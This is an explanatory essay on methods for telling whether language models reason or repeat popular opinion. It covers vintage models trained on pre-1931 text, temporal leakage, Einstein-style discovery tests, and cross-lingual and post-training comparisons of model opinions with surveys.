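When a model solves an open problem in mathematics, the answer may be new to everyone. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, describes one of the strongest cases in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a very large class. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction.

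The training text contained many opinions about whether the conjecture was true, so a bare "yes" wouldn't show that the model had reasoned. But the text contained no proof. The model must have drawn on published definitions and techniques, as any mathematician does, but repeating text can't explain how it combined them into a valid proof, in which each step depends on the ones before it.

AI systems have had other successes like this one. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved during six months in which AI systems produced many new results, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Counterexamples can come from trying many candidates, but they made up only a fifth of the AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results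 over the past decade.

These proofs don't show whether a model reasoned when it gave an opinion on euthanasia or property tax. Developers can use a proof checker to train a model and discard failed attempts, but they have no such program for most moral arguments. Popular opinion also has less influence on a proof, because few people have an opinion about the fortieth step of an argument in complexity theory. But the training text contains ready-made answers to most moral questions, and a model can repeat them without reasoning.

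### New questions and old opinions

The methods above look for an answer that came from the training data. With opinions, the supporting arguments come from there too. Suppose a hospital can print one artificial kidney a month and has to choose between the patient who has waited longest and a younger one who would gain more years of life. People have argued for decades about how waiting time and years of life gained should affect who gets a donated organ. A model can repeat one of their conclusions with "donated" changed to "printed", even if nobody has written about printed kidneys in this way. By Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, the older debate is a soft duplicate of the new question, and nearly every question about a common moral disagreement has such duplicates.

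The detection methods help little here. An overlap search for the printed kidney would find nothing. The Zero-CoT Probe depends on questions that are hard to answer without working through them, but anyone can state an opinion immediately, whether or not they reasoned about it earlier. A model can often restore the hidden option in a survey without having seen the survey, because the option is a standard one like "strongly disagree".

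Even a test with an answer key may not distinguish reasoning from repeating popular opinion. Reddy M and Karmakar reworded 100 MMLU questions to describe things indirectly instead of naming them, and the models' accuracy fell most in law and in a subject called Moral Scenarios, by about 20 points in each. Those figures are imprecise because there were only about 17 questions per subject, and indirect descriptions can make a question harder for anyone. The more serious problem with Moral Scenarios is that its questions ask what is wrong by ordinary American moral standards, so the correct answer is by definition the popular one. A model that had never seen the test could get full marks by reporting public opinion.

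A researcher can give the question new premises. Suppose they add that a printed kidney gives patients of any age exactly five more years. The younger patient would then gain no more than the older one, and a model that still prefers her because she would gain more years is repeating an argument that no longer applies.

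## Testing models trained only on old text

Researchers can take a question beyond the arguments in a model's training text by adding new premises to the question or by choosing which text the model is trained on. A vintage model is trained only on text from before a chosen date, so it can't repeat an opinion that people formed later. If it gives an answer that became popular only after that date, it must have got the answer some other way, unless later text slipped into its training data.

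Owain Evans, who co-created TruthfulQA, proposed models trained only on old text in a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*. A model trained on text up to 2019 could read early reports of the pandemic and forecast the next six months, which human forecasters often got wrong. A model trained on text up to 1989 could try to reinvent the web or quantum computing. Researchers could also measure how surprising a new idea, such as special relativity, is to a model trained only on earlier text.

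The most useful way to tell reasoning from repeating popular opinion is to compare two models that have the same design but were trained on text from different periods. In 1930 most geologists who wrote in English rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents had moved, and today nearly all of them accept it. A researcher could describe two continents on an invented planet and ask both models whether they were once joined. In one version, the rocks and fossils on the facing coasts match, and in the other they have nothing in common. If the models repeat popular opinion, the one trained on older text will answer "no" to both versions and the modern one will answer "yes" to both. If they reason, both should answer "yes" to the first version and "no" to the second.

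### Asking a modern model to forget

Telling a modern model to answer as someone would have in 1930 doesn't remove later knowledge from its weights, though it is much easier than training a model on old text. Backtests have the same problem. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's apparent foresight may then be memorised hindsight. For example, a modern model playing a physicist of 1904 might name the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether as the most important open problem, because later textbooks present it as leading to relativity. That answer would come from hindsight even though it contains no fact from after 1904.

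*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a model with only 774 million parameters (weights) that cost about $1,440 to train. GPT-1914 wrote less coherently than GPT-4o but reproduced the style of its period much better than a modern model did.

As a compromise, Evans suggests training a model on text from all periods, labeling every document with its date, and then asking the model for answers from a particular year. He doesn't count the result as a true vintage model, because later material could still affect the answers. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) makes the same distinction between a model limited by its training and one that acts as if it were limited.

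### Talkie and its modern twin

The best-known vintage model is talkie-1930, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers ended the training data at 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to the end of that year.

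Levine and colleagues also trained a modern model with the same design and amount of computation, but on web pages. It scored higher on standard tests on average. When they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap shrank by about half, and the two models scored about the same on basic language understanding and numeracy.

The twin models' training texts differ in scanning errors and mix of subjects as well as date. Levine and colleagues suspect that the first two differences explain part of the remaining gap between the models. Training a third model on web pages with artificial scanning errors would show how much the errors matter.

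The wording of test questions can also put a vintage model at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-parameter vintage model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913, and had a modern model rewrite 2,048 common-sense questions in older English. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the modern Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Talkie's score barely changed.

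*Chronologic*, a later study by other researchers (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), tested talkie and its twin on 866 questions taken, with their answers, from texts published between 1831 and 1930. It checked whether each model gave the real answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones.

| Model | Filling gaps in a text | Writing for a given setting | Knowledge and inference |
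|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

Each question had three to seven wrong options, so guessing would score at least 12.5%. Qwen scored below that in the first two columns, probably because the wrong options included modern-sounding passages, and a model trained on modern text assigns these a higher probability. Its choices seem to have followed what is common in its training text. But when the models wrote their own answers, commercial models did much better than talkie.

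Some of the later work is not about reasoning. Breen, in *Who does Talkie say it is?*, turned individual neurons in talkie up or down and asked the model who it was. The answers ranged from an Egyptian sin-cleanser to Rebellion personified. The Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor reported in *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) that Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack had found serious historical distortions in talkie. We should expect some distortion, because publishers printed some people's views far more than others', and a vintage model can at best reflect what they printed. The popular answer in talkie's training text may therefore differ from what most people thought in 1930, which matters especially for the moral views of past periods.

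Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, at the level of GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. In mid-September, their page still listed the release as planned, and there has been no sign of it since.

### A program in a language from the future

Levine and colleagues also gave talkie-style models and their modern twins the HumanEval problems, which are in Python, a programming language that dates from 1991. Each prompt included a few Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models did far worse than their twins, though they improved slowly with size. All the vintage models' correct programs were either one simple line or a small change to an example.

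Talkie's most interesting solution was a function that decodes a cipher. The prompt contained the encoding function, which moves each letter of a word five places along the alphabet, starting again at "a" after "z". If "a" is 0, then "y" is 24. Adding 5 gives 29, and the remainder after division by 26 is 3, or "d". To write the decoding function, Talkie copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus. Decoding "d" then gives 3 − 5 = −2. In Python, the remainder of −2 after division by 26 is 24, or "y".

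Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The model can't have memorized the solution, because its training text predates 1931 and Python didn't exist then. It did have help from old books on ciphers, which explain that reversing the shift decodes a message, and from the names of the two functions, which contained the words "encode" and "decode". Applying the idea of reversing a shift to an unfamiliar notation would still be a small piece of reasoning. It was also partly luck that Talkie's edit worked, since the same edit would have failed in C, which gives −2 as the remainder.

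A less flattering explanation is that talkie copied the function with a random change and had many chances to hit the right one. The line contains three plus or minus signs. Suppose that in 5% of its attempts a model copies the line and reverses one of the three at random. Each attempt then has a 1 in 60 chance of being right, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − (59/60)^100 ≈ 0.81

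One success among 100 attempts is therefore weak evidence of understanding. Counting how often talkie reversed each of the other two signs would help show whether it succeeded by chance. If it reversed the right sign 30 times and the others only once or twice, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A researcher could also change the premises, for instance by giving talkie an encoder that subtracts 5, or by asking for a second encoder, which requires no sign change.

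### Measuring temporal leakage

Temporal leakage occurs when training data contains information from after its intended cutoff date. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and which laws he signed, talkie answered Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office more than two years after the model's cutoff, and listed several New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues had filtered the training text for anachronisms, but an earlier version with 7 billion parameters had clearly learned about Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

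One way to look for leakage is to measure how much descriptions of later events surprise the model. If the model gives a description the probability P, its surprise in bits per byte is

−log₂ P / (length of the description in bytes)

where a byte is usually one character. At 1 bit per byte, a description of 100 characters has a probability of 2^−100. An increase of 0.1 bits per byte makes it 2^10, or about 1,000, times less probable.

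Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Its surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is roughly what we would expect if its training text didn't cover these events. But unfamiliar names and words would also raise surprise, even when the event was easy to foresee.

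Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured several models' surprise at the descriptions, including that of a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B. The vintage models' surprise rose around their cutoffs, while Llama's stayed flat and fell slightly for recent events. So the later descriptions aren't harder to predict for a model trained on text about the events.

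These averages can hide leaks about particular events, so Luo and colleagues also tested recall. They described an event to the model and asked whether it knew of the event and what year it happened. The relaxed score required some correct information beyond the description, and the strict score also required the correct year. A modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged the answers. These are the results for four models after instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that teaches a model to answer requests.

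| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events: strict | Earlier events: relaxed | Later events: strict | Later events: relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A score of zero on later events means little if the model can't recall earlier ones either, as Luo and colleagues note. When a model recalls none of n events, the 95% upper bound on its true recall rate is about 3/n. For talkie, tested on 1,025 later events, that bound is 0.29%. But talkie recalls only 34.5% of earlier events, so its training text might cover up to 0.29%/0.345, or about 0.8%, of later events as well as it covers earlier ones. The same calculation gives about 4% for GPT-1900. For Mr. Chatterbox it gives more than 100%, so its score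 of zero is no evidence against leakage.

Even talkie's strict score missed leaked knowledge that a single question about 1936 revealed. Such knowledge may be too garbled to earn full marks. In its answer about Roosevelt, for example, talkie dated the Emergency Banking Act of 1933 to 1935.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series. The library catalogue listed each series under the year it began, so volumes from decades later passed the filter. Leaks can also come from modern introductions to old books. Evans describes a subtler leak that no filter removes. It comes from people preserving the documents they later come to care about. An archive of physics from before 1905 may contain more of the work that led to relativity than a physicist of the time would have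 thought worth keeping.

### Scanning errors and modern teachers

Nearly all text from before 1931 has to be scanned and converted by letter-recognition software before a model can train on it. Levine and colleagues show a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* on which the software turned "Emerald City" into fragments and punctuation marks. In their experiments, models trained on such text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription programs, which use language models, make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts, so a developer may have to choose between a weaker model and one contaminated with modern knowledge.

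Instruction tuning poses a similar problem because ready-made examples of helpful answers are modern. Levine and colleagues started with material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour, and mention that the 7-billion-parameter version answered in bulleted lists afterwards.

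After tuning, talkie's relaxed recall of later events rose from 0.3% to 0.9%, or from about three events to nine. Its recall of earlier events rose more steeply, from 8.8% to 53.3%, so the simplest explanation is that talkie got better at answering questions and gave slightly more of the later information that had already leaked into its training text. It may also have learned some facts from Claude during tuning, along with how to respond.

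Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. A program rejected any training answer that contained a word or numeral missing from the historical passage it was based on, except for a short list of words like "the" and "this". Modern models still helped write and select the questions. Evans suggests using a weaker vintage model to produce extra training text for a stronger one, and Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage models as judges too.

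A modern teacher's influence matters a great deal when a vintage model seems to discover something. Michael Hla's *Machina Mirabilis* describes GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model he trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Before instruction tuning, the model's answers favoured the classical physics of the period. After tuning, its answers sometimes included the claim that light comes in definite amounts, which resembles the hypothesis Einstein published in 1905. Hla thinks the model was most likely parroting.

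The phrase "definite amounts" may have come from the instruction tuning. According to Luo and colleagues, the tuning used answers that a modern language model had written freely, and the new physics appeared only afterward. The old text could also have supplied the phrase, since Newton had argued that light consists of particles and nineteenth-century books still discussed the idea. Changing the premises would help to show whether the model is reasoning. A researcher could describe one experiment in which light delivers energy in lumps and another in which some quantity varies smoothly. If the model finds "definite amounts" in both, it is repeating a phrase.

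### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, in which an AI system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported in February 2026 that he would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) had already set out a procedure for such tests. The developers first submit their training method to a committee, which then chooses a historical breakthrough and collects the data available before it. The system trains on these data and receives the questions that scientists of the time couldn't answer. It may ask for the results of any experiment that was possible then. To pass, it has to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one or a more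 general theory that includes it. It may also declare that it can't solve the problem.

The hardest part is asking the questions without hinting at the answers. Benrimoh and colleagues want historians of science to reconstruct what puzzled the discoverers beforehand, and they don't want the questions even to imply that an answer exists. But their own example for special relativity contains a hint. They suggest asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Einstein derived time dilation from his theory, so the question already includes part of the discovery.

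A prompt can also hint that the answer must be revolutionary. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that both Uranus and Mercury strayed from their predicted orbits. An unseen planet, Neptune, explained Uranus's orbit. Many astronomers expected another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, to explain Mercury's, but the error was in Newton's theory. Mercury is therefore a good divergent question for a vintage model. To catch a model that proposes a new law of gravity whenever a prompt mentions an anomaly, the researcher could add invented planetary systems in which an unseen planet is the right answer.

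Language is another obstacle for Hassabis's version. Einstein and many of the physicists he relied on published in German, while talkie and TypewriterLM were trained almost entirely on English. A vintage model that had never seen the relevant papers would face a harder problem than Einstein did.

### Can a language model make the leap?

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that today's language models would fail even with perfect data. The paper starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, and induction finds a rule that fits many cases. Abduction proposes a new explanation for a surprising fact.

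Zahavy says that induction couldn't have led to general relativity, because Newton's theory of gravity already fit almost all the data. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's weight is proportional to its inertia, and astronomers blamed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit on a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. A program searching for a better fit would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction couldn't have led to the theory either, because it needs axioms to start from.

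Einstein found his starting point for general relativity in 1907 by imagining that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. This led to the equivalence principle, that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy attributes this leap to Einstein's ability to simulate a physical experience. A language model has only words for such experiences, so Zahavy thinks it would need an interactive simulated world where it could try things out. He grants that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory.

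If Zahavy is right, the 1911 cutoff in Hassabis's test is too late. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to predict that gravity bends light, so a model trained on text up to 1911 could pass the test without making the leap that Zahavy considers impossible for it. A cutoff at the end of 1906 would test whether the model can make that leap.

Several replies deny that abduction needs a body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, give the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in units of hν, a constant times the frequency. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy, and no bodily experience suggested Planck's solution. They also cite a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction from quantum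 field theory. This wasn't possible in 1911, because quantum field theory didn't exist yet. In *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026), Farmer defends a narrower claim, that one can recognise two separately developed structures as the same thing by finding a representation that shows what they share. The equivalence principle may be an example, since it identifies gravity with acceleration.

Planck's example is good evidence that a scientist can make such a leap without imagining a physical experience. It is weaker evidence for another of Balani and Panda's claims, that Planck had no data from which to infer his hypothesis. In October 1900 he fitted his radiation formula to new measurements of infrared light, and only then looked for assumptions that would produce the formula.

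Balani and Panda argue that a system gives up a rule only when keeping it carries a physical penalty, and that a model with fixed weights faces no such penalty. As evidence, they cite results in which models' accuracy fell from 100% to 17% on harder causal problems while the spread of their output probabilities hardly changed. These results show that the models judged their own reliability poorly, which is a serious weakness, but they don't show that a model can't drop an assumption when it finds a contradiction.

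Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested whether models can do that. They gave 14 models incomplete mathematical structures to fill in, first without constraints and then with constraints that rule out the simplest completion. In the smallest example, a hidden set contains one marked element, and an operation on the set leaves that element in place. Applying the operation twice returns every element to its starting point. The simplest answer is a set with only the marked element. The constraints then require that the operation move something and that the set have at most three elements. The only answer is now a set of three in which the operation swaps the two unmarked elements, since a single unmarked element would have nothing to swap with.

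Without constraints, three commercial models gave the simplest answer in 106 of 108 trials, so it was their default. With constraints, they gave the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials. Across all models and experiments, the excluded default appeared only once in 13,300 answers. The study is a good example of how to use a divergent question, because the researchers measured the popular answer for each model instead of assuming it.

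Shi and colleagues point out that they supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to work out which constraints to impose. Similarly, people chose the statement that the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture had to establish. Zahavy's claim that models are structurally incapable of the leap looks too strong, since Planck didn't need the only mechanism Zahavy offers for making it. But none of these results shows a language model choosing new axioms for physics that nobody had asked for.

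### When a weak model fails

Models trained only on old text are so far too weak for their failure to discover relativity to show much about what language models can do in principle. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, GPT-1900's base model scored 23.9%, about the same as guessing. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%, compared with 51.6% for the small modern model Qwen3-4B. Some of the questions require science discovered after the old models' training text was written, but models at this level would still be unlikely to discover relativity.

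Suppose that some language models can make discoveries like Einstein's, but that one as weak as GPT-1900 would still fail 999 times in 1,000. If no language model can make them, it fails every time. The likelihood ratio for a failure is therefore 0.999, so by Bayes' rule a failure barely changes the odds that some language models can make such discoveries. A success would be strong evidence that some can, as long as the researchers could rule out leakage, leading questions and lucky guesses among many attempts.

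Benrimoh and colleagues also accept that failure isn't conclusive, because a system might need more data than existed before the discovery. They still expect at least some systems capable of such insights to pass, since people become experts in a field after reading far less than a language model does.

The supply of old text will continue to limit vintage models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT. Evans estimates that a leading model needs perhaps 50 trillion words. Paraphrasing old documents would produce more training text, but it wouldn't add observations that nobody recorded.

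*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws as well as on historical discoveries. Researchers could then use the strongest current models, because no training text could reveal the laws of a newly invented world. The laws would have to differ from real physics in ways that matter, though. If objects in the artificial world attracted each other with a force that fell with the square of the distance, a model could try Newton's law first.

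## Separating inference from culture, language and company training

Vintage models show that an answer can depend on the period of the training text. Which answer is popular also depends on the country, the language and the company that trained the model. A model that opposes the death penalty may be repeating the majority view in one country, the usual view of people who write in English online, the view of the people who rated its answers, or its developer's policy. A model that disagrees with one of these views may be repeating another, so the disagreement doesn't show that it reasoned.

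### Popular with whom?

Each source should leave a different trace.

| Source of the answer | Trace to look for |
|---|---|
| One country's public | Answers match that country's surveys better than other countries' |
| Authors of English web text | The base model already gives the answer, in other languages too |
| People who rated answers | The answer appears or grows stronger in post-training and matches surveys of people like the raters |
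| The developer's policy | The answer appears in post-training or under the developer's instructions, and differs between companies |
| Reasoning from the premises | The answer changes when relevant premises change, in every language |

A researcher can look for these traces by asking both the base model and its post-trained version the same question in several languages, with and without naming a country, and comparing the answers with survey data. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) recommends the World Values Survey, whose latest wave covers 66 countries, with over 1,000 respondents in each and questionnaires in more than 50 languages.

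A developer's policy is easiest to identify when it is a written instruction. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied a feature of the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain users' posts. Grok supplied supportive context more often for posts that opposed abortion than for posts that defended abortion rights. The researchers traced the difference to one of X's guidelines for the model.

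### What should change and what should not

A model should judge an argument's validity the same way in every language. If a lease requires two months' notice, five weeks is too short whether the question is in English, Turkish or Korean. Answers about local law or custom should vary by country, but not by language once the question names the country. A tenant in Germany has to give the same notice whether she asks in German or Turkish. If the question names no country, a model may reasonably use the language as a clue to where the user lives.

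A researcher can also write premises that override a custom. Diners usually tip in the United States and usually don't in Japan. The researcher asks, in English and in Japanese, whether a diner should leave a tip if her only aim is for her waiter to get more money. In one version the waiter keeps all tips, and in the other the owner does. A model that repeats local custom will answer "yes" to both versions in English and "no" to both in Japanese. A model that repeats American custom in every language will answer "yes" all four times. A model that reasons should answer "yes" when the waiter keeps the tips and "no" when the owner does, in both languages.

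Differences in a model's skill between languages can look like differences in culture. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) found that two models' accuracy on reading and mathematics questions varied only moderately across 43 languages. *XLGoBench* (2026), which uses algorithmic puzzles, found that the tasks with gaps between languages differed from model to model, although all the models solved the simplest puzzles almost perfectly. A test of culture should therefore use simple premises, and culturally neutral questions of the same difficulty can show whether the model can handle that difficulty in each language.

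A program can learn to judge whether an argument is valid regardless of the language it is written in. For the SemEval competition on syllogisms, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small network on examples generated from rules. It scored 100% on the multilingual questions with no content effect, and 89% when the questions also contained distracting premises. But this was a specialised classifier, and its success doesn't show that a general-purpose model's answers about inheritance or euthanasia are independent of popular opinion.

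### Comparing a model with surveys

The standard method of comparing models with surveys comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and compared nine models' answer probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with N ordered options, the agreement score is

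1 − W/(N − 1)

where W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps along the scale that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The score for a group is the average over all questions.

The base model davinci's answers matched those of liberals (0.774) and conservatives (0.773) about equally. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.683 with conservatives. Its answers were relatively closer to those of liberals, but they matched both groups less well than davinci's had. Santurkar and colleagues observed that text-davinci-003 tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

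This score can be misleading as a test of whether a model echoes a group. Suppose 60% of a group answer "yes" and 40% "no". A model that always answers "yes" scores 0.6, while one that flips a coin scores 0.9. The coin-flipping model scores higher because its split of answers is closer to the group's, even though the other model always repeats the majority view. A better measure of echoing is how often the model's most probable answer is also the group's most common one.

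*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. The researchers gave an Anthropic model each question as written, then asked how someone from a named country would respond, then translated the question into Russian, Chinese or Turkish. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America, and asking in Russian didn't change this.

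Naming Russia brought the answers closest to the Russian survey overall, but some of them were stereotypes. About 31% of both Russians and Americans said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave this answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked to respond as a Russian. It seems to have repeated a popular misconception about Russians.

### The same questions in several languages

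More recent studies disagree about how much the language matters. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) put the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online test, to five models in three languages, four times each. These are the scores on the test's economic scale, which runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

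| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 |

In English, the three OpenAI models have almost the same score, so a researcher who tested only in English would conclude that their economic views hadn't changed between generations. In French, their scores differ by up to 6.6 points. French public opinion doesn't easily explain this, because GPT-3.5 is further right in French than in English, while GPT-5.2 is further left. If both had picked up the views of French speakers, they should have moved towards the same position.

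*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, and Mistral's model on 50.0%. Grok's answers matched on 83.3%, but many of those matches could be due to chance, because Grok said "yes" to only 6% to 17% of the proposals, depending on the language. If it had answered at random at those rates, all four answers would have matched 61% of the time. For GPT-5.4, which said "yes" to nearly half the proposals, that figure is 13%.

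When a model's answers change with the language of the prompt, they may move away from the views of the people who speak that language. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) asked people and models whether medical answers should be consistent across languages or adapted to each. Among medical professionals, 57% of Americans preferred adaptation, compared with 35% of Germans. But the models shifted towards consistency when prompted in English and towards adaptation when prompted in German.

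### Why the same answer everywhere proves little

A model that gives the same answer in every language may have reasoned each time, or one dominant culture's view may have spread through all its languages. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) showed in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* that opinions can spread this way. They tested 15 models on 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and kept the six whose answers varied least when the wording changed. These six models' answers showed few differences between languages.

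Weeber and colleagues then trained two of the models on statements from English-language party manifestos, making one version of each more left-wing and another more right-wing. Their answers to the same test statements as before shifted almost equally in all five languages, so teaching a model opinions in one language is enough to change its answers in the others. Matching answers in five languages are therefore closer to copies of one vote than to the independent votes in Condorcet's theorem.

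English can also influence an answer while the model is reasoning. *XLGoBench* found that most of the models it tested tend to write their reasoning in English even when the question is in another language. Models from different companies also give similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that people's preferences varied widely within each of five countries, while 21 models gave similar responses in almost all of the five languages tested.

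Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) compared how much language and model influence moral verdicts in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*. They had eight models judge up to 105 short moral stories in six languages and collected 1.1 million replies. Verdicts from the same model in two languages had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for verdicts from two models in the same language. Both figures are high partly because every model condemns the obvious wrongs.

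To remove this shared pattern, the researchers subtracted the models' average verdict on each story in each language. In 39 of 48 cases, a model's differences from the average in one language were most similar to its own differences in another, against about 5 cases expected by chance. When the models answered in free sentences, the figure was 15. Each model therefore has moral leanings that it keeps across languages. All eight models read the same stories, so the premises can't explain why their verdicts differed. The most likely cause is training, though some models may also have reasoned better than others.

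### What post-training adds

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows which opinions post-training added. Two commercial models are a poor comparison because they may differ in other ways. For example, OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model than davinci. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training the same base models on different sets of example replies and measuring their stances during training.

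Bhatia and colleagues trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and it became 38 percentage points more likely to take a neutral position on immigration. It came close to its peak neutrality within the first 9% of training. GPT-3.5 often gave neutral replies, so the model probably learned another company's policy from those conversations. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, it became 15 points more likely to support immigration. Later training on preferred and rejected replies usually changed stances less, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points.

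In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They trained models on 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. On questions covered in training, models that answered directly exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the examples took the Democrats' side, the models sided with Democrats more than 70% of the time.

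When the models reasoned in writing first, their answers stayed close to the training mixture. This reflects the examples more fairly, but it isn't evidence of reasoning in the sense used here, because the number of examples on each side is not a premise of the question. Smaller models trained on the first models' replies also acquired the preferences, even when those replies came from ordinary tasks without opinion questions.

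Post-training can move different models' opinions in opposite directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of several models on conflicts between personal preference and cultural norms. Post-training moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards allowing personal preferences, and moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards following the norms.

### The opinions that reward models favour

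Post-training often uses a reward model, a network that scores answers so that training can strengthen the ones with high scores. Developers usually train it on people's choices between two answers, so it may pick up the opinions of those people. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven openly available reward models on two collections of human opinions, the American polls of Santurkar and colleagues and an international set called PRISM. To compare the models with people, Yang converted the reward r for each option into a probability:

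P(option) = exp(r) / Σ exp(r)

where the sum runs over all the options.

Overall agreement with people depended mainly on the reward model, and ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 on PRISM. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was largely similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the American polls. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Yang found no evidence that prompts describing a target group could overcome these biases.

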